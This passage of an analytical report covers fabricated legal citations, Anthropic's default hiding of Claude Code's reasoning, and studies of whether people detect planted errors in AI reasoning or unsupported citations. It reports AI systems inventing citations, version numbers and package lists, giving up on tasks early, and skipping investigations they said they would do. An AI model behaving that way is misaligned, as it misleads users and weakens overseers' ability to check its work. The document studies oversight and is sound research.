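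The financial penalties are usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was about $110,000, including awards of legal fees. Courts also punish what lawyers do after someone finds the error. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 partly because she had not been forthcoming about her use of AI. Leniency towards lawyers who admit their errors encourages prompt correction, but it doesn't necessarily lead lawyers to check citations before filing.

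Lawyers have told courts that they didn't have enough time to check their citations. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and draw on less famous cases, which a lawyer is less likely to know from memory. The researchers call sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied" and note that filings with invented citations kept increasing despite them.

AI use was growing and courts were looking harder for errors, so that increase could have happened even if sanctions deterred some lawyers. The apparent fall in 2026 may be due to better models rather than sanctions. Charlotin's quarterly totals combine courts that have special AI rules with courts that don't, so they can't be used to compare the two. A better test would check every citation in a random sample of filings from both kinds of court, before and after the rules took effect.

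Software could take over some of the checking. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, access to legal search tools and had it examine 1,300 excerpts, many with planted errors. It caught 84.4% of the errors, but judging by its published scores, more than half of its warnings were false alarms. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of warnings in real filings, where false citations are rarer, and a lawyer in a hurry might start to ignore them all.

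## Claude Code and the hiding of reasoning by default

A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation without the AI company's help, but users can see only as much of a model's reasoning as the company releases, and Anthropic has released less of it over time.

### From full traces to summaries

When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it hid the raw reasoning trace from users and had ChatGPT show a model-written summary instead. The developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company's reasons, which included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the trace. OpenAI also did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their models on o1's reasoning, and objected to the decision.

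In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. R1 showed users its whole trace. *What Is Reasoning* explains that open-weight models reveal their traces, while companies usually hide the traces of closed models.

Anthropic's approach was at first closer to DeepSeek's. In documentation online in October 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. The company wrote that summarising kept the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse", but did not specify the misuse. When it launched Claude 4, it said that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need summarising. Its rules are now stricter, and it says that several current Claude models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

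ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now mostly offer users a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic turned this summary off by default in Claude Code.

### How the text disappeared from Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding assistant. A developer describes a task in a terminal, a text-only window, and the model reads files, edits them and runs commands, sometimes for hours. Developers used to be able to follow its thinking as it worked.

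In February 2026 Anthropic condensed the display, replacing the names of the files Claude was reading with lines such as "Read 4 files". Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. He wrote that the model now worked for much longer without stopping and that its output could "quickly become overwhelming in a terminal", but he conceded that the new design had "missed the mark for a subset of our users". Anthropic then changed an optional "verbose" mode to show the file names again and put the reasoning behind a keyboard shortcut, Ctrl+O, so at that point users could still see it on demand.

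Claude Code then stopped requesting the summaries. Anthropic's *Changelog* records this under version 2.1.89, released on 1 April, and names a setting, showThinkingSummaries, that restores the summaries in interactive sessions. Anthropic's *Week 14* (2026), a digest of that week's releases, mentions the change under "Other wins". The rollout had begun earlier. In one heavy user's logs, the text was missing from 1.5% of thinking blocks on 5 March, 58% on 8 March and all of them from 12 March.

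With Ctrl+O, a developer who saw Claude do something strange could open the thinking and look for the reason. Under the new default, this worked only if the developer had already changed the setting. The records on the developer's own computer don't contain readable reasoning. The programmer Patrick McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that he inspected them and found a 600-character signature but no text. The signature is an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and only Anthropic has the key. McCanna advises developers to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

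### One user's 6,852 sessions

In early April someone filed a complaint about Claude Code as issue 42796 on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the account as that of Stella Laurenzo, the chip company's senior director of AI. The analysis behind the complaint is also available in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote the analysis from 6,852 session files covering 30 January to 1 April, which contain 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command).

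Its main claim is that the hiding of thinking "correlates precisely" with a fall in the quality of Claude's work. The analysis used the length of the encrypted signatures to estimate how much the model was reasoning once the text was gone. In 7,146 blocks that still had both, signature length and text length were closely correlated (0.971).

| Period in 2026 | Estimated median length of thinking | Text in the logs |
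|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters | Visible |
| Late February | 720 | Visible |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 | Almost all visible |
| From 12 March | 600 | Hidden |

These estimates undercut the main claim. Claude's thinking became two thirds shorter while users could still read it, and got no shorter when Anthropic hid it. The number of files Claude read per edit, which the analysis treats as a sign of care, also fell mostly before Anthropic hid any text. It was 6.6 up to 12 February, 2.8 in the week of 16 February and 2.0 in the two weeks after 8 March.

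The share of the user's prompts with signs of frustration did rise around 8 March, from 5.8% to 9.8%, and interruptions became several times more frequent. But only a few days earlier, Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how hard the model works. The user had also gone from running one to three sessions at once in February to running five or ten or more, spread over ten projects. Because all three changes came within about a week, it's impossible to tell from the logs how much each contributed.

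In the analysis, a script that stopped Claude from giving up early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This difference means little because the script probably wasn't running before 8 March, since the user wrote it in response to Claude's giving up early.

In the discussion under Cherny's reply, the report's author accused Anthropic of cutting Claude's thinking to about a tenth and hiding it so that no one would notice. But the report itself estimated that thinking had fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level. The timing also fits the accusation poorly, because anyone reading the display in late February could have seen how short the thinking had become. The only record of Anthropic's motives is what it has said, but hiding the text made any later cuts harder for users to detect.

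### Anthropic's reply and its postmortem

Cherny answered on GitHub and copied his comment to Hacker News. He wrote that Claude Code hid thinking "since most people don't look at it", that the change affected only the interface, and that skipping summaries reduced delay. He attributed the shorter thinking to two other changes. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on 9 February, it had made "adaptive thinking" the default, letting the model decide how long to reason. In early March, it had lowered the default effort level to medium.

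The February change fits the logs well, since the period of long thinking ended on 8 February. The effort level can't explain a decline that had already happened by the end of that month. Cherny also suggested that Claude, analysing the logs, might have mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking. That is a reasonable worry about an analysis written by a model, but it doesn't affect the main estimates, because the largest drop came while the text could still be measured.

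On 23 April the company published a postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which admitted three faults.

| Fault | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting older reasoning in sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
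| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The display change is not among them, though it is easy to confuse with the bug because both involved removing thinking. The bug deleted reasoning from the conversation history that the model works from, so Claude continued without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. The display change hid the reasoning from the user but kept it in that history.

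In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a note on the postmortem, Willison (2026) concludes that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models themselves were not to blame. The postmortem only partly supports the analysis of the 6,852 sessions, because the instruction to write shorter messages came after the analysis's data ended, and none of the three faults explains the decline in February.

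Cherny was mostly right that the change was limited to the interface. The estimated length of thinking was about the same before and after the text disappeared, as one would expect if the model was reasoning as before. But the change also removed the text from users' own logs. According to the postmortem, "an orthogonal change in how we display thinking" suppressed the deletion bug in most terminal sessions, which is partly why Anthropic's testers missed it. If that was the same change, as seems likely, it affected more than the display, although in this case it spared many users from the bug.

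#### Turns with no reasoning at all

A further exchange suggests that the display could be useful even to people who don't read it closely. A user sent Anthropic the identifiers of five bad sessions, and Cherny examined the transcripts. In the turns where Claude had made things up, including a version number for a payment service and a list of software packages, it had produced no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny blamed adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off.

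Five sessions chosen by a dissatisfied user are weak evidence, and the same user soon reported similar trouble with adaptive thinking turned off. But if the pattern is real, a blank where the thinking normally appears would be a useful warning, even to users who never read the thinking. With summaries off, users can't as easily tell whether Claude reasoned without showing it or didn't reason. Another commenter complained that hiding the details had made this kind of problem harder for ordinary users to understand.

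### Is it true that most people don't look?

Cherny gave no figure for how many people looked at the thinking, and Anthropic's changelog, weekly digest and postmortem don't include one. "Most" could mean anything from 51% to 99%, and it could refer to people, sessions or individual blocks of thinking. In February he had written, also without numbers, that most users preferred the condensed display after more than a month of testing inside the company.

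The remark is still plausible. People rarely opened sources in the chatbot studies described earlier, and a developer running several sessions has even less time to read each session. But those studies measured different displays and users, so they can't provide the missing rate for Claude Code.

It would be hard to measure how often developers read the thinking. When it scrolls past on the screen, they can read it without pressing a key, so there is nothing to count. After February, they could press Ctrl+O to reveal it, but this also revealed the output of other agents and automated scripts, so a press would not show that someone wanted the thinking. A count from that period would also be affected by Anthropic's decision to hide the thinking by default.

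A count of key presses would miss some readers of the thinking. A developer called gck1, replying to Cherny, had written software that scanned the thinking of unsupervised agents for telltale phrases. When Claude described a fix as "pragmatic", the software interrupted with an instruction to produce a correct one. That developer could be relying on every block of thinking without opening any of them. The count would also miss McCanna and benvanik, who went to their log files.

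#### Speed and copying

Anthropic's documentation supports Cherny's other reason, reduced delay. It says that leaving out the summary lets the answer start sooner, because the server doesn't have to send the thinking first. The same page says that producing summaries adds "minimal" delay, so the time saved on each reply may be small. Anthropic hasn't published a measurement for Claude Code. Customers pay for the full reasoning whether or not they receive the summary.

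Several commenters instead suspected that Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from training models on Claude's reasoning. OpenAI gave a similar reason for hiding o1's reasoning, and it would make sense as a reason for Anthropic to withhold the raw trace. But it is a poor explanation for switching off summaries by default, because a competitor could change the setting. Delay and lack of use explain that decision better.

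### What the minority lost

Developers who missed seeing the thinking described specific uses for it. One commenter, trb, often saw Claude note that it needed to look into several things to understand a problem, then go ahead without doing so. Seeing the note let trb interrupt and send Claude back. Another, AquinasCoder, would realise from the thinking that the original request was missing an instruction. Wowfunhappy sometimes used it to stop Claude from following a wrong assumption, but more often read it after a failure to work out what to change before trying again.

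Others in the same discussions found the visible reasoning less useful. The commenter andersa had often seen Claude write "confusing off-track nonsense" in its thinking and then do the right thing, so interrupting it would have wasted time. Another pointed out that the code is a better guide than the thinking to what the software does. People who comment on such a change are those who care about it most, so their comments can't show how common any of these uses is.

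They suggest that people need the thinking mainly when something goes wrong. A developer who reads it in one task out of 50 would appear to ignore it, even if that one reading saved an afternoon. An average over all tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much that developer would lose if it were hidden.

Hiding reasoning by default can take it away from many of the people who use it, even if a setting can bring it back. In an invented example, 50 out of 1,000 developers rely on the thinking display, and the company turns it off by default because the other 950 never look. If four in five of those 50 never find or change the setting, 40 of them lose the display. Only 1% of developers would then be using it, which would seem to justify the decision and might even justify removing the setting.

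It is realistic to assume that most Claude Code users keep the default. After Anthropic lowered the default effort level to medium, it added startup notices and a visible selector, but most users stayed on medium. Their behaviour was a poor guide to their preference, because users told the company they would rather have the higher level as the default, and Anthropic restored it. Anthropic had announced the original change in a dialog box, but one developer wrote under Cherny's comment that they noticed it only when the results got worse, and lost about a day's work.

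Anthropic restored the higher effort level within five weeks, but from Opus 4.7 onwards it has also left out summaries of the models' thinking by default for developers who call its models directly. This change isn't evidence that users accepted hidden thinking. The backlash that Fortune (2026) described in April, with cancelled subscriptions and users who felt "gaslit", was about Claude Code's performance, so it doesn't show how many people wanted the thinking back.

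The report on the 6,852 sessions proposed that Anthropic state how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) each reply used for thinking, even if the reasoning itself stayed hidden. Users could then notice a sudden drop without reading anything, but the number would not help them work out why a particular edit was wrong.

Anthropic has since begun testing another compromise for developers who build on its models. It keeps the reasoning hidden but shows short progress updates that some models write between actions. In the documentation's example, Claude says it has confirmed the cause of a login fault and is about to edit a particular file. A developer who knows that the fault lies elsewhere could stop it at that point. The updates would be less useful for explaining a failure afterwards, because a sentence or two leaves out most of what the model considered and rejected.

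## Whether people who read the reasoning find its errors

Claude Code's users could describe mistakes they had caught by reading the thinking, but not the ones they had missed. To count missed errors, researchers have to plant errors in reasoning, show it to people and record who notices. Everyone in such an experiment is shown the reasoning, so the results show what people could gain by opening it, regardless of how many would normally do so.

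### Errors planted in moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 US crowdworkers and showed each of them one case: a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. Half of the verdicts matched the scenario's label in a published collection, and half contradicted it.

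OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote the reasoning, and a newer model and two people checked that it was sound. The researchers then left some pieces of reasoning unchanged and altered one important sentence in each of the others. In an invented example, a picture shows a woman wheeling away a bicycle that, according to the description, her neighbour has lent her. Sound reasoning might be that the bicycle belongs to the neighbour, the neighbour agreed to lend it, borrowing with the owner's consent wrongs nobody, and the behaviour is therefore acceptable. The table applies the researchers' editing rules to this example and gives the share of participants in the real experiment who reported an error.

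| Change | Result in the invented example | Reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The neighbour agreed to lend it." | 15.5% |
| Omission: delete the sentence | The reasoning never mentions the neighbour's agreement | 39.4% |
| Contradiction: reverse the sentence | "The neighbour refused to lend it." | 69.0% |
| Hallucination: add an unsupported detail | "She has left a thank-you note." | 66.3% |

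Since 15.5% of people reported an error in sound reasoning, some of those who reported one in altered reasoning were probably objecting to something else. If $f$ is the rate for sound reasoning and $d$ the rate for altered reasoning, a rough estimate of the share who noticed the planted error is

$$\frac{d-f}{1-f}$$

This gives 28% for omissions, 63% for contradictions and 60% for hallucinations.

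The low figure for omissions may be partly harmless, because a reader who remembers that the neighbour lent the bicycle can fill in the missing sentence without noticing the gap. But readers would miss important gaps in the same way, and omissions were the most common fault Park and colleagues found in reasoning that six models produced without any planted errors.

The six AI models that the researchers asked to find the errors also did worse on omissions, catching 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. In a separate test, a prompt that defined the three kinds of error raised the share of omissions caught from 31% to 79%, with no increase in false alarms. A similar checklist might help human readers, but Park and colleagues did not test one on people.

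#### Disagreeing with the verdict

People reported more errors when the verdict contradicted the scenario's label, even if the reasoning was sound.

| Reported an error | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

A wrong verdict made people more suspicious of the reasoning in general, but not much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. The gap between sound reasoning and reasoning with a contradiction was 51 points when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong. The added suspicion may have been fair, because an argument that ends in a wrong moral verdict arguably has a mistake in it somewhere, even if the checkers passed it.

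Planted errors also did little to reduce agreement with wrong verdicts. Average agreement with those verdicts was already low when the reasoning was sound (2.54 out of 7), and it ranged from 2.07 to 2.81 when the reasoning had an error. Agreement with correct verdicts fell further, from 5.86 to between 4.62 and 5.15. Most participants could judge the behaviour for themselves, so bad reasoning mainly made them doubt correct verdicts.

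Confident wording such as "definitely" or "it is evident that" made people less likely to report an error. The rate was 40.5% with confident wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording such as "perhaps". These averages are too low to cover flawed reasoning alone, so they seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well. Confident wording had no detectable effect on agreement or trust.

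### Short looks and long traces

Park and colleagues asked people whether the reasoning had an error. Without that question, people may not look for one. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 people each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Most of them saw highlighted data, a bar chart or a text showing which facts about the student, such as grades or debts, had counted most in the AI's prediction. These explanations came from simple prediction methods rather than a language model's reasoning, but people had to read them for the same purpose.

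In the hidden attention test mentioned earlier, an explanation included an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants who saw the explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Text explanations made people more willing to switch, but they seem to have persuaded some readers whether or not the AI was right. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a text explanation switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. These two rates are imprecise because they come from only part of a group of 74. Participants' final accuracy was 72.3%. They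 would have scored about the same by accepting every suggestion, since the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

A raw reasoning trace takes much more effort to read than a bar chart. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate the reasoning behind five answers about which events in a person's life had happened at the same time. One group of 25 saw the full traces of DeepSeek's R1. Of the other three groups, one saw summaries of those traces, each under 100 words, another saw explanations a model wrote afterwards, and the third saw short traces a program built from the relevant facts.

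On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 with R1's traces and 4.55 with the summaries. They rated their frustration at 4.58 with the traces and 2.04 with the summaries. They also found the traces more mentally demanding (4.65 compared with 2.87), though that difference was just short of statistically significant.

Ratings like these support the companies' choice to show summaries, at least for users' comfort. They don't show which format makes errors easier to find, because Bhambri and colleagues didn't ask anyone to find one. Summaries leave steps out, and the participants in Park and colleagues' study noticed missing steps less than other errors.

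### Law-school admission questions

Explanations helped much more in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 science and engineering students ten difficult logic questions, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly. All the students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and three of the four groups of 20 saw something extra.

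| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone. Because 60% of the AI's answers were right and 40% were wrong, the gain breaks down as

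$$0.6 \times (89.2 - 62.5) + 0.4 \times (47.5 - 27.5) = 16 + 8$$

Two thirds of the improvement therefore came from people accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected, and the rest came from catching errors. Each group had 20 students, who were each given four wrong answers. The group with explanations corrected 38 of its 80 wrong answers, and the group without them corrected 22. The difference is substantial, but the paper prints the same test result for correction as for overall accuracy, so it is hard to tell how certain the difference is.

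The students with ChatGPT's explanations were also the only group to score higher than the 60% they would have got by accepting everything. As in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, this result depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with a different assistant, reading the explanations would give them a higher score than accepting everything only if the assistant was right less than about 81% of the time.

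#### Why explanations helped here

In the trivia experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Several differences could explain the better result on the LSAT. One is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each sentence of an explanation against the argument on the page. To check an explanation of a trivia answer, such as one about the Mariana Trench, a reader has to know the facts already or look them up.

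Another difference was that the explanations in the trivia experiment defended a single answer, whereas Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for one or two sentences on each of the four options, including how it related to the argument. When ChatGPT chose the wrong option, its text therefore also described the right one, and students could compare the two. Finally, the students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer and may have been better at logic than the average online participant.

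The same team's experiments with visual puzzles make it less likely that the students or the pay explain the earlier result. In one, 100 students from similar backgrounds, on the same pay, chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The AI was again right on six puzzles out of ten. Its answers raised students' accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no reliable difference. Students who read explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers.

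In another experiment, 27 students worked on each puzzle in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation (either text or a heatmap). But the explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

For the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote three or four lines supporting the answer it had chosen, and it sometimes needed help counting the shapes. The two sets of experiments differ in the model, the prompt and the type of problem, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences.

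### Redesigned displays

Three research groups have tested whether a better layout makes reasoning easier to check than plain text does. They showed people reasoning in several formats and measured which errors people caught and which formats they liked.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates check solutions to school maths problems. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A solution with a unit error might convert the 60-inch width to 6 feet instead of 5, which a reader could catch by dividing by 12. Each student saw ten solutions, either as plain text or in one of three interactive displays, which showed the steps as highlighted text, simple code, or a graph of linked boxes.

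Students with plain text judged 73.5% of solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% to 85.6% for those with interactive displays. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. Finding the faulty step is a better test. Students with plain text found it 66.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% for highlighted text, 80.1% for code and 85.2% for the graph.

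All three displays also repeated the key quantities next to the problem and gave each one its own colour. These shared features may have helped more than the graph itself, since the differences between the three displays were small enough to be due to chance. Students with the graph averaged 57.9 seconds per solution and those with plain text averaged 64.7, but this difference could also be due to chance.

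#### The format people preferred

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six non-interactive formats for showing reasoning. Fifty participants, mostly recruited through announcements in university classes, saw the same problem solved in all six. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and questions about a set of passages. GPT-5 wrote the solutions, and the researchers planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of them.

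In the most popular format, Plan-and-Solve, the assistant states a plan and then follows it. This was the overall favourite of 26% of participants, while 22% preferred an ordinary chain of thought. Participants located 95.5% of the errors in the ordinary version but only 57.1% in the version with a plan. They also raised more false alarms about correct solutions when the solutions included a plan (19.2%, compared with 7.7%).

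The percentages are consistent with participants finding 21 of 22 errors in the ordinary version and 12 of 21 in the version with a plan, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The false-alarm rates are consistent with 2 and 5 false alarms out of 26 sound solutions, which is too few to show a real difference. Participants thought the format that splits a problem into smaller questions was the best for critical evaluation. They located 90.5% of its errors but gave false alarms on 20.8% of its sound solutions, which is again about five people.

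Plain text did much better here than in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where students located only 66.1% of the errors in it. One reason could be that Lim and colleagues showed participants sound and flawed solutions to the same problem, so an error could stand out by comparison. They also planted only two kinds of error, while Zhou and colleagues used nine, including missing steps. Given these differences, the 95.5% is weak evidence of how many errors people would find in a solution shown on its own.

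#### Graphs for words and for pictures

In Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), *GRAPHIONALE*, 204 people from Prolific worked on either verbal or visual puzzles. In a typical verbal puzzle, participants read what someone did at different hours and had to determine when that person could have gone to the park. The visual puzzles were grids of shapes with one panel missing. Participants gave an answer, read an AI's reasoning, and could then change their answer. In 5 of the 15 puzzles, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

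Half of the groups read the reasoning as text with headings and bullet points. The others saw a graph in which lines connected each conclusion to the statements that supported or opposed it. Both versions came from the same argument, so any difference in results should come from the presentation.

On verbal puzzles, people with the graph followed the AI to a wrong answer 14.4 percentage points less often and corrected its wrong answers 12.7 points more often. The benefit appeared only on hard questions, where corrections rose by 18.2 points. On visual puzzles, the graph reduced corrections by 23.3 points and made people reject more of the AI's right answers.

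Participants' opinions were the reverse of these results. Those with the graph were less satisfied than text readers on verbal puzzles and more satisfied on visual ones. One participant in the verbal group complained that "once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic". A useful display may feel this way when the reasoning is bad, since the difficulty is a sign to the reader that something is wrong. For the visual puzzles, participants asked for highlighting on the shapes themselves. When a box describes a pattern in words, the reader still has to find it in the picture.

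| Display and comparison | Effect on finding or correcting errors | Users' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive graph instead of plain text, maths (Zhou and colleagues) | 85.2% of faulty steps located, up from 66.1% | Liked it more |
| Plan-and-Solve instead of an ordinary chain of thought (Lim and colleagues) | 57.1% of errors located, down from 95.5% | Slightly preferred it |
| Argument graph instead of text, verbal puzzles (Wang and colleagues) | Corrections up 12.7 points | Liked it less |
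| Argument graph instead of text, visual puzzles (Wang and colleagues) | Corrections down 23.3 points | Liked it more |

The maths experiment was the only one in which the same display improved both performance and satisfaction. A company that chose its reasoning display by asking users which they liked could easily pick one that helps them less.

### When reading helps

Reading the reasoning helped most in tasks where readers could check a step with what was in front of them, by redoing a sum, comparing a claim with the argument in an LSAT question, or looking up an hour in a list of activities. It helped much less with the visual puzzles, where the explanation and the evidence were in different forms.

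People can miss even checkable errors when nobody asks them to look. Most people in the trivia experiment accepted a wrong answer even when the explanation given with it showed it was wrong. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study, who had to say whether each solution was wrong and where, located about two thirds of the errors in plain-text solutions. The tasks differ in other ways, but someone who opens a reasoning display out of curiosity is more like the trivia participants, who weren't asked to look for errors.

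Knowing the subject should help too, though none of these experiments gave the same reasoning to experts and beginners to test this. The maths students had all taken a course beyond high-school level and were checking problems meant for children. A child still learning to convert inches into feet would probably have missed more. But in the study of student dropouts, people who said they knew the subject well spent no more time on explanations than others, and were no more or less likely to change their minds. Self-rated knowledge of a subject like education may be a poor measure of whether someone can spot a bad prediction.

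Willingness to think hard may matter as much as knowledge. In Wang and colleagues' verbal puzzles, the graph reduced how often people followed wrong answers by 19.5 percentage points among those who said they enjoyed demanding thought. It made no reliable difference for the others. People who choose to open the reasoning may resemble the first group. If so, seeing it could help them more than it would help the average user.

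It is plausible that people find more errors when the reasoning is short, but the evidence is indirect. R1's long traces frustrated readers, and the experiments in which people found many errors used short texts. Zhou and colleagues' solutions had four to seven steps, and Lim and colleagues' averaged about four. But no experiment covered here varied the length of the reasoning and then counted the errors people found. Success with four-step arithmetic problems is also weak evidence of how many errors people would find in the thousands of blocks of thinking that a heavy Claude Code user accumulates.

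Errors are also rarer in ordinary use than in these experiments, which makes false alarms more important. Let $p$ be the share of reasoning that contains an error, $d$ the chance that a reader reports an error when there is one, and $f$ the chance that they report one when there isn't. The share of reports that are justified is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

If one piece of reasoning in ten were flawed, only 33% of the errors people reported would be real, given the detection rate ($d = 0.69$) and false-alarm rate ($f = 0.155$) that Park and colleagues measured for contradictions. For omissions, the figure would be 22%. Even with the much better rates that Lim and colleagues measured for an ordinary chain of thought, it would be only 58%, so a user who followed up every suspicion would spend a lot of time checking sound reasoning.

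## Whether cited pages and displayed reasoning are reliable evidence

Reading carefully helps only if what the user opens is good evidence. A cited page may not exist, may not support the claim beside it, or may support the claim but be unreliable. The system may also have written the answer first and then looked for a page to go with it. A user who clicks will notice a missing page at once but has to read an existing page to notice that it doesn't support the claim, and the other two problems may leave no sign.

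The best-known study of news answers is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 20% had major accuracy problems, and 31% had serious sourcing problems, a category that combines missing, misleading and wrong attributions.

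The 31% is a poor description of any of the four assistants. The full report by the EBU and BBC gives a sourcing rate of 72% for Gemini and less than 25% for each of the others. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged

$$\frac{4 \times 31 - 72}{3} \approx 17\%$$

The study came out in October 2025, so these rates are for models the companies have since replaced. The broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's project page, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The 2026 audits cover newer models but mostly measure one kind of failure at a time.

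### Pages that do not exist

The invented court decisions described earlier are the best-known example of this failure, but chatbots also invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to open every address that ten systems had cited. When an address failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had probably existed and later gone offline. If it had none, they classed the address as hallucinated.

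The ten systems used models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 5% and 18% of the web addresses they cited did not load, and 3% to 13% had no archived copy. Gemini's Deep Research, which searches at length and writes a report, had the highest rates. In a second test with questions written by experts, 4.2% of addresses from Gemini 2.5 Pro did not load, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate was 4.0% for mathematics but 17.4% for healthcare.

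Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented addresses lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that block automated visitors. But they would count a real page as invented if the archive had never saved it, which raises the estimates.

Newer models seem to invent fewer of the addresses they cite. Amani and colleagues used the same categories and found that only 1% to 2% of cited addresses were invented, both in the donated conversations and in their tests of 2026 models such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions also differed, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

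This is also the easiest of the four failures for software to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool for testing links, fewer than 1% of the links in the models' final answers were confirmed broken. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20%, but in a sample of these, most either opened in an ordinary browser or led to sites that block bots.

### Pages that do not support the claim

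A cited page can load and be on the right subject without supporting the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports answering questions from a set of 130. A program matched each claim to its citation and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts.

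All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to relevant pages, but only 47.7% of its claims passed the factual check. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate, at 76.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.5%, and GPT-5 Mini scored lowest among the proprietary models, at 38.9%. A user who opened GPT-5.4's links and only glanced at the headlines would nearly always have been satisfied, although about half of the claims lacked support.

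The check was strict, and a claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it, or left the judge uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been intended to cover them.

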